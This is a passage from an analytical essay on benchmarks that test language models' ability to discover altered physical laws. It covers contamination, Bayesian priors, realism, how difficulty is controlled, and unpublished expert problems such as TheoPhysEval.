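Three measurements would be enough to tell which of the nine laws applied. In a complex system, the agent could combine each candidate law with the known helper equations and check which one matched its measurements. A model that had memorised the list should therefore do fairly well even on hard laws in complex systems. None of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested scored above 12.5% there, which is some evidence that they had not memorised the list.

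DiscoverPhysics is better protected because half of its worlds are private, though researchers can request access to them. The paper reveals much of the answer key for the public half by printing a sample answer for each world with the judge's comments, which include details such as the strength of the central source in the expanding world.

Comparing scores on the public and private worlds could help detect contamination, but Wiemann and Smith report only overall scores for all 22 worlds, and several later studies used only the public ones. The public worlds may also be harder. The EvoSCM study measured a single-attempt pass rate of 7% for GPT-5.5 on the public worlds, while Wiemann and Smith measured 21.7% on the full set. If the two set-ups were comparable, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 36% of attempts at the private worlds. Any such gap would have to come from difficulty, because GPT-5.5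 is older than the benchmark and cannot have trained on the published worlds.

Older models could therefore serve as a baseline. If newer models improved much more on the public worlds than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely cause. No published study appears to have made this comparison or shown that a company trained a model on a benchmark of altered laws.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) illustrates how such training could help. Its agents carry lessons from one run to the next in three public DiscoverPhysics worlds. A new run changes only the measurement noise, so an agent that returns to a world faces the same hidden law. The paper treats transfer between worlds, where the law changes, separately. The agents' learning is disclosed, so their improvement is not evidence of hidden contamination. But if records of such runs entered a later model's training data,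 that model could benefit in the same way without anyone knowing.

Training can also raise scores without revealing any answers. Models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, so Wiemann and Smith expect that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success, could improve the models' results. They caution that the models might get better only at DiscoverPhysics and not at scientific discovery in general.

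The most reliable defence is to keep replacing the laws. Zhao and colleagues can rerun the program that builds SciGame on newer papers, and Yang and colleagues can generate new scenes for LongChang. Zhao and colleagues compared success on the altered laws with the release date of each source paper. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the tasks based on papers from as late as September 2026 than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of generalisation. The check is modest because all the papers were meant to be newer than the models' training data, and the companies that built the models supplied the training cutoffs.

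### When a low score reflects a strong prior

A model that remembers the answer looks better at inference than it is. A strong prior can also lead us to underestimate a model's ability, because even a perfect reasoner needs a lot of evidence to abandon a law it has good reason to trust.

Suppose the force between two objects is 1 at some starting distance. At twice that distance, it falls to $2^{-2} = 0.25$ under the textbook law and to $2^{-1.5} \approx 0.354$ under an altered law with exponent 1.5. The altered law is true. The model receives repeated readings at the doubled distance, each with a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. Before the first reading, it assigns the textbook law 1,000 times the probability of the altered one.

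By Bayes' rule, each reading $y$ multiplies the odds in favour of the altered law by how much better that law predicts $y$. The logarithm of this factor is

$$\ln\frac{P(y \mid 1.5)}{P(y \mid 2)} = \frac{(y-0.25)^2 - (y-0.354)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The readings scatter around 0.354, so the second square averages $\sigma^2$. The first averages $\sigma^2 + d^2$, where $d = 0.1036$ is the difference between the two predictions. The average gain per reading is therefore

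$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{0.1036^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.536.$$

To reach even odds, the gains have to add up to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$, which takes

$$\frac{6.91}{0.536} \approx 12.9$$

readings on average, or about 13. At that point a perfect reasoner is still undecided between the two laws. Some sets of readings are luckier than others, so the examiner can only calculate the chance that it favours the altered law:

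| Readings | Prior odds 1,000 to 1 for the textbook law | Prior odds 10 to 1 | Even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 47% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 89% | 97% |
| 30 | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

The reasoning is flawless in every column. An examiner who gave a model four readings and saw it score 1% might conclude that it could not infer laws from data, even though it differed from a model that scored 85% only in its prior.

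A warning that the laws may differ moves a model to the right in this table, because it lowers the odds on the textbook law without adding any evidence about the new one. Wiemann and Smith begin every session with such a warning, which a model could reasonably treat as a hint that the laws have changed, since there would be little reason to give it otherwise.

The warning does not identify the law that replaced the old one. If the model gives the textbook law a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among 20 alternatives, the textbook law is still 20 times as probable as the correct alternative. The model then needs $\ln 20/0.536 \approx 5.6$ readings on average to reach even odds between the two, less than half as many as before.

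Lower confidence in the textbook law helps a model in an altered world, but makes it more likely to reject that law wrongly in the real one. If the textbook law holds, a perfect reasoner with even prior odds will wrongly favour the altered law 15% of the time after four readings. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the textbook law, this happens less than once in 100,000 cases.

A strong prior doesn't excuse a wrong answer here, because the choice of experiment matters far more. If the agent halves the distance instead of doubling it, the two laws predict forces of 4 and 2.83. The difference is almost 12 times the noise, so a single reading would easily overcome prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

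That excuse is even weaker when the measurements are exact. In a noise-free NewtonBench task, GPT-4.1 without Python measured the correct ratio for an exponent of 1.5 and still submitted the textbook law. One well-chosen experiment can be enough to solve SciGame's identification tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of the original and altered tasks based on recent papers after just one. Weaker models often failed such tasks on altered classical laws even with four observations, and those failures were real mistakes.

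Many low scores have other causes. As well as sorting the 50 failed runs of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by cause, Wiemann and Smith recorded the stage at which each one went wrong:

| Where the run failed | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right idea, wrong code | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong conclusion from the data | 10 | 5 |
| Ignored a contradiction | 8 | 2 |
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
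| Missed the relevant signal | 1 | 0 |

The model had the right idea in 16 of the 50 runs, so it failed at programming rather than inference. In another eight, its hypotheses never included the right kind of law. This amounts to an extremely strong prior, because extra readings cannot raise the odds of a law that is not among the hypotheses.

### Telling recall, strong priors and weak inference apart

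An examiner needs a run without observations, a matched real version of each altered law, enough data to identify the law, and a record of what the model was told. Each rules out a different explanation for the score.

The run without observations shows what the model expects before it sees any data. If the model writes the real law, the evidence has to overcome that expectation. If it writes the altered law, then probably either the benchmark leaked into its training data or the alteration was easy to guess.

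The matched real version shows whether the model can handle the equipment, the calculations and the answer format. A model that fails in both worlds probably has trouble with one of these, or with inference in general. A model that succeeds only in the real world may reason carefully but have a strong prior, or it may have ignored the data and recited the textbook law.

More data can distinguish a careful reasoner from a model that ignores the data. In the example above, going from 4 readings to 30 raises the careful reasoner's success rate from 1% to 95%, while the other model's stays at zero. The examiner can calculate the careful reasoner's success rate before testing any model, and it is a fairer standard than a perfect score. With 13 readings and prior odds of 1,000 to 1, for example, sound reasoning can succeed at most 51% of the time.

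A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's prior. A cleaner experiment than the guided version of LongChang would add only a warning that the laws may be altered, in both the real and the altered world. If the model had a strong prior, the warning should help it in the altered world and cause some false discoveries in the real one. If the model could not infer the law, the warning might stop it from reciting the textbook formula but would not help it find the right one.

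SciGame comes closest to this design, although its four fixed observations are often too few. When agents choose their own experiments, an examiner could calculate the prior odds from their initial stated confidence in each hypothesis, then check whether that confidence changes as much as Bayes' rule requires. Stated confidence might not match what drives the model's choices, so the examiner should also check whether the model changes its submitted law when the updated odds favor a different one.

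## What altered worlds lose in realism, and how hard they are

Even a test that fully rules out recall can be a poor measure of scientific ability, because its worlds may be too simple or their difficulty may be unknown.

### Perfect instruments and small systems

NewtonBench and SciGame add no random error in their main tests, and DiscoverPhysics adds only a little. Wiemann and Smith acknowledge that their worlds also lack systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. Averaging repeated readings reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

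Suppose gravity follows the textbook inverse-square law, but a distance sensor always reads 0.1 too high. An agent measures the force at true distances of 1 and 2. The force falls by a factor of 4, while the sensor shows 1.1 and 2.1, so the agent calculates an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(2.1/1.1)} \approx 2.14.$$

Repeating the measurement a thousand times would give the same answer. Only a measurement at a new distance helps: between true distances of 2 and 4, the apparent exponent drops to 2.07, which a single power law cannot explain. In a real laboratory, a faulty sensor is usually a likelier cause of a strange exponent than a new law of nature, but an agent in an altered world rarely has to consider this possibility. SciLaws-Bench comes closest to testing this because it takes its errors from real data. However, it removes local trends from those errors, which could also remove an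 offset like this one.

The worlds are also small. DiscoverPhysics typically has no more than about 35 particles, and LongChang has a room of balls and boxes. Zheng and colleagues compare NewtonBench to J. J. Thomson's cathode-ray experiments, which led to the discovery of the electron. They contrast this with the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists reconstructed statistically from petabytes of collision data. They also concede that real researchers have to devise their own apparatus, while a NewtonBench agent is given one. DiscoverPhysics adds some realism by hiding particles, and LongChang does so by letting the model build equipment, but none of these tests appears to include an instrument that can give wrong readings.

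### One changed law among many unchanged ones

Real laws also depend on one another. The speed of sound in a gas follows from Newton's second law and how the gas resists compression. One NewtonBench law makes that speed proportional to the temperature instead of to its square root. A consistent world would also need a different gas or different mechanics, but the task tests neither, so it doesn't reveal the conflict.

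Gravity shows how far a single change can spread. Let a planet with angular momentum $L$ per unit of mass move under a pull of $k/r^n$. Its distance from the star obeys

$$\frac{d^2r}{dt^2} = \frac{L^2}{r^3} - \frac{k}{r^n},$$

where the first term is the outward effect of its sideways motion. On a circular orbit of radius $r_0$ the two terms cancel. If something nudges the planet outwards by a small distance $\varepsilon$ without changing $L$, expanding both terms gives

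$$\frac{d^2\varepsilon}{dt^2} = -(3-n)\,\Omega^2\,\varepsilon, \qquad \Omega^2 = \frac{k}{r_0^{\,n+1}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the planet's angular speed. For $n$ below 3, this is the equation of a spring, and the planet swings gently in and out around the circle. For $n$ above 3, the sign reverses and the nudge grows. At exactly 3, nothing brings the planet back.

With $n = 4$, a nudge of one part in a million grows to about 14% of the radius within two orbits, and the planet then falls into the star or escapes. An examiner who chose this exponent could not give the model a table of planetary periods, because no planet would stay in orbit. The model could still find the law by measuring the force directly, but it would lack the kind of evidence that led Kepler and Newton to their laws.

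A smaller change can add evidence instead. If gravity weakens with distance as $1/r^n$, a nearly circular orbit completes one in-and-out swing in $1/\sqrt{3-n}$ of a revolution. For $n = 2$ that is one revolution, so the orbit closes. For $n = 1.5$ it is 0.82 of a revolution, so the planet's closest point shifts backwards by about 66° with each swing.

NewtonBench's altered gravity laws all have exponents below 3, the point at which stable classical orbits become impossible. But one easy version of Coulomb's law falls as $1/r^3$, so it could not hold an electron in a stable orbit around a nucleus. This doesn't affect the benchmark, because the agent only has to find the force between two charges.

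Other alterations conflict with a more basic expectation, that the pull on an object shouldn't depend on whether we count it as one thing or two. Let a 10 kg object attract a 2 kg block, then treat the block as two 1 kg halves at the same distance. The table gives the pull in units of $G'/r^{1.5}$:

| NewtonBench law | Pull on the whole block | Pulls on the two halves, added |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: product of the masses | 20 | 20 |
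| Medium: product squared | 400 | 200 |
| Hard: sum squared | 144 | 242 |

The medium and hard laws hold in NewtonBench, though a physicist could reasonably rule them out before doing any experiment. Zheng and colleagues accept that some of their laws are implausible and present them as stress tests of reasoning. Zhang's Decay World has a similar fault, because an orbit's radius, speed and period cannot all shrink at the same rate.

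Changing a law coherently takes more work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes two research-level problems on an altered electromagnetism. A charge's influence normally travels through empty space at the speed of light, but in the altered theory it arrives slightly later, by an amount that depends on a small length $d$. A charged particle is then affected by its own past motion, so predicting where it goes requires its whole history and not just its current position and velocity. The particle's own field also supplies part of its mass, and one of the problems lowers the mass in the equations by about 4% to compensate. Both problems state the altered rule, so they test deduction. GPT-6 Astra solved both with web access and one without it.

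### Whether the missing parts matter

A bare world has clear advantages for testing inference because the examiner knows the true law, can calculate whether the data are sufficient, and has fewer possible causes to sort through when a model fails. Zheng and colleagues argue that isolating variables to find a mathematical relationship is the same process in every science. A model that measures an exponent of 1.5 with perfect instruments and still submits 2 is unlikely to do better with a faulty sensor.

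The objection is that altered worlds leave out much of what makes science difficult. Chandra and colleagues say a well-defined calculation comes late in a theorist's work, after someone has built a theory, found a good question to ask about it and made that question calculable. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher switches to an easier one that is just as interesting. In the group's experience, current agents do this badly, though the group says it can't quantify the impression. Most altered worlds give the agent its question. They also prevent it from checking a new law against everything else that is known, as a researcher would, and sometimes penalise it for trying.

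Both arguments are probably partly right. Only evidence about transfer can show how much each one matters, and nobody seems to have compared scores in altered worlds with success in real research.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* provides the nearest comparison. GPT-6's scores on the simulated and real versions of a problem were almost unrelated (r = 0.06). GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points in the simulated worlds but by only 1.2 points on real data, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the reason may be that noisy data limit how far any formula can improve on the best published one.

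The real data also came with scientific constraints, and formulas that fitted the data did not always meet them. When one model's formula fitted better than another's on the same problem, it was also the more scientifically valid in 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that does not exist.

A direct study of whether altered-world scores predict research performance would test the same models in altered worlds and on real research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) could supply the projects, since physicists built its tasks from their own research. Stronger models tend to do better on everything, so the study would also have to check whether altered-world scores predict research performance better than ordinary physics benchmarks do.

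### Two causes of a falling score

Most models find fewer of NewtonBench's hard laws than its easy ones. Zheng and colleagues note that at harder levels the formulas are both more complex and further from what the models saw in training. The two changes happen together because, under their rules, each mutation moves a law away from the original and is also supposed to make it more complex.

The symbolic regression program PySR uses no knowledge of physics, so its results cannot depend on how far a law is from the textbook version. This helps to separate the causes of difficulty. On the altered speed-of-sound laws in the direct setting, PySR found 83% of the easy laws, 25% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, so complexity alone can sharply reduce the success rate. But difficulty also depends on the solver. GPT-4.1-mini with Python found all the easy and medium laws and 25% of the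 hard ones, so the medium laws were no harder for it than the easy ones.

One of NewtonBench's gravity sequences happens to keep the size of the formula constant:

$$G'\,\frac{m_1^2 m_2^2}{r^2} \;\rightarrow\; G'\,m_1^2 m_2^2\, r^2 \;\rightarrow\; G'\,(m_1^2 + m_2^2)\, r^2$$

Each version has six operators and seven variables or numbers, and each step moves the law further from Newton's. But the last step makes the law harder for a reason unrelated to familiarity. An agent can solve a product of powers one exponent at a time, which it can't do with a sum.

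A better comparison would keep the formula exactly the same and change the story around it. Newton's law of gravitation has the form $Cab/c^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are masses and $c$ is a distance. Fourier's law, which gives the heat flowing through a slab, has the form $Cab/c$, where $a$ is the area, $b$ the temperature difference and $c$ the thickness. An examiner could present each formula under each story, with the same numerical ranges and the same number of measurements:

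| Hidden formula | Model told it is gravity | Model told it is heat flow |
|---|---|---|
| $Cab/c^2$ | Textbook law | Altered law |
| $Cab/c$ | Altered law | Textbook law |

Suppose a model succeeds in 95% and 80% of runs in the top row, and in 85% and 97% in the bottom row. Its success rate would be 15 percentage points higher with the matching story in the top row and 12 points higher in the bottom row, an average of 13.5. Neither the formulas nor the stories can explain that average by themselves, because each formula and each story appears once in a textbook law and once in an altered one. A further version with inputs labelled only $a$, $b$ and $c$ would show whether the right story helps the model or the wrong one hinders it, which SciGame could not determine.

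To measure the effect of size, the examiner could multiply the formulas by $e^{-c}$. Under the gravity story, $Cab\,e^{-c}/c^2$ and $Cab/c$ each differ from Newton's law by one change, but the first is longer. Counting changes measures distance only roughly. The examiner should also check that a new formula is not a textbook law from another field, as one of NewtonBench's Bose–Einstein variants is. Zhang is suitably cautious in calling the easy-to-hard ordering of the three invented worlds a design hypothesis.

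### Random systems and filters

Generating laws at random avoids any particular textbook law but makes difficulty harder to control. The logistic map, $x_{t+1} = \mu x_t(1-x_t)$, shows why. Suppose a program draws $\mu$ evenly between 0 and 5 and starts $x$ between 0 and 1:

| Value of $\mu$ | Share of draws | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20% | Dies away to zero |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | Settles at one value |
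| 3 to 3.57 | 11% | Repeats a cycle |
| 3.57 to 4 | 9% | Mostly chaotic |
| 4 to 5 | 20% | Grows without limit |

Most of these systems make poor test items. With $\mu = 2$ and a start at 0.1, the sequence runs 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486, 0.4996 and then stays at almost exactly 0.5. A model can predict the rest by repeating 0.5, and it can learn almost nothing about the law from the later values. At $\mu = 4$, the system is chaotic. A small error doubles at each step on average, so an error of one in a million spoils the forecast after about 20 steps. Even a model with the right formula would fail a long forecast if its constant were very slightly wrong.

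Designers therefore filter what their programs produce, as Panda did. Yang and colleagues run automated tests on each new LongChang scene to check that objects behave as the altered law requires, including when they touch equipment the tested model might build. A language model then reviews the program and the test results, and rejected scenes go back for revision.

A filter can also reveal information. If a designer kept only the chaotic logistic maps, a solver who knew this would know $\mu$ to within about 6% before seeing any data.

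### Proofs, programs and people as yardsticks

A solvability proof can show that a hidden law is within reach, but not that it is easy to find. Zheng and colleagues' proof describes a solver that fits every formula in a finite family to noise-free data and keeps the one that matches. Such a family can be enormous. The medium law $G'(m_1m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$ combines six variables or numbers with five two-input operators. NewtonBench has five operators of that type, and each of the six places could hold a mass, the other mass, the distance, the constant or a number. With 42 possible tree shapes, that makes

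$$42 \times 5^5 \times 5^6 \approx 2 \text{ billion}$$

formulas of this size, although many are equivalent. A solver needs good expectations about which ones to try.

A symbolic regression program such as PySR is a more practical reference point, because a task it can solve from the same data doesn't require knowledge of physics. In NewtonBench's direct setting, PySR predicted the easy laws more accurately than every language model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it came fifth on the hard ones. It could not serve as a baseline for the simple and complex systems because it can't work through the helper equations.

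Human scores would help most in judging how hard these tasks are, but they are largely missing. The main results of NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics, LongChang, SciGame, SciLaws-Bench and Zhang's study include scores only for models. In most of these studies, people chose the laws, wrote marking schemes or checked the automatic judges, but did not attempt the tasks under the models' conditions. Gravity-Bench includes an expert's solutions, which show what careful planning can achieve but not how well a typical physicist would do.

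Wiemann and Smith mention two other benchmarks that show why human scores are useful. People solve the puzzles in ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, with near-perfect accuracy, so a model's low score there reflects a weakness in the model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists score 65–74% and the leading models over 90%. LongChang has no human scores to compare with GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate of 16.7%. If physicists with the same 100 turns also found about one law in six, the low rate would mainly reflect the difficulty of the room. Physicists would also start with a strong belief in ordinary physics, so their scores would show how much that belief hinders a competent investigator.

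### Unpublished problems from working physicists

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues tried to keep answers out of a model's memory in another way, by asking specialists for problems whose solutions had never been published. TheoPhysEval contains the 50 problems that resulted. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Some came from old research notes. More often, a contributor changed the parameters of a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applied.

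The problems were close to solved before the team released them. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% in preliminary results from September, and that GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90% of the full set. When the team showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed to errors in the solutions instead. The contributors corrected them, and Astra's score rose to 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without:

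| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Judging by the corrections, roughly one reference answer in ten was wrong. The Yale team found a worse version of the same problem when it re-graded older benchmarks.

Models can also draw on memory when a problem's answer is unpublished. Many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, yet most agents did about as well when they couldn't look them up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. Some mistakes also resemble those that altered laws are meant to expose, in which a model uses outside knowledge that doesn't fit the problem. One problem changes how the flow around a pair of vortices weakens with distance. Claude Opus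 5.5 solved it without web access, but with access it used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. In another problem, Gemini and GLM applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional case.

The only problem in the set that no model solved is also the closest to a test with an invented law. The model sees a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients. The contributor's answer uses fractional derivatives and a delayed term, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". Other equations also fit the curve, and the team would have accepted any good fit. With web access, Astra wrote only about 3,000 tokens on this problem, compared with an average of 18,000, so it may have stopped searching early. One somewhat unfair problem is weak evidence that models are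 worse at induction, and little else in the set tests induction, because nearly all the other problems are about working out the consequences of known physics.

Unpublished problems are also hard to replace. Contributors had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project for the benchmark, and the problems are now public. Some contributors used AI to help solve their problems, so the team cannot rule out earlier leaks. Raju told Kagan-Kans that researchers can keep giving models open questions, "but that's not an evaluation," and that there would be no second version of the benchmark.

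Altered worlds are easier to renew and better suited to testing induction, while the unpublished problems involve physics that experts recognise as real work. A test could combine these advantages by carefully altering a theory and withholding the new rule. For example, an examiner could simulate charges under the delayed electromagnetism in TheoPhysEval, give an agent the recorded motion, and ask what had changed. The examiner would first have to check that the recordings were enough to distinguish a delay from other changes, such as a different force law or extra drag.
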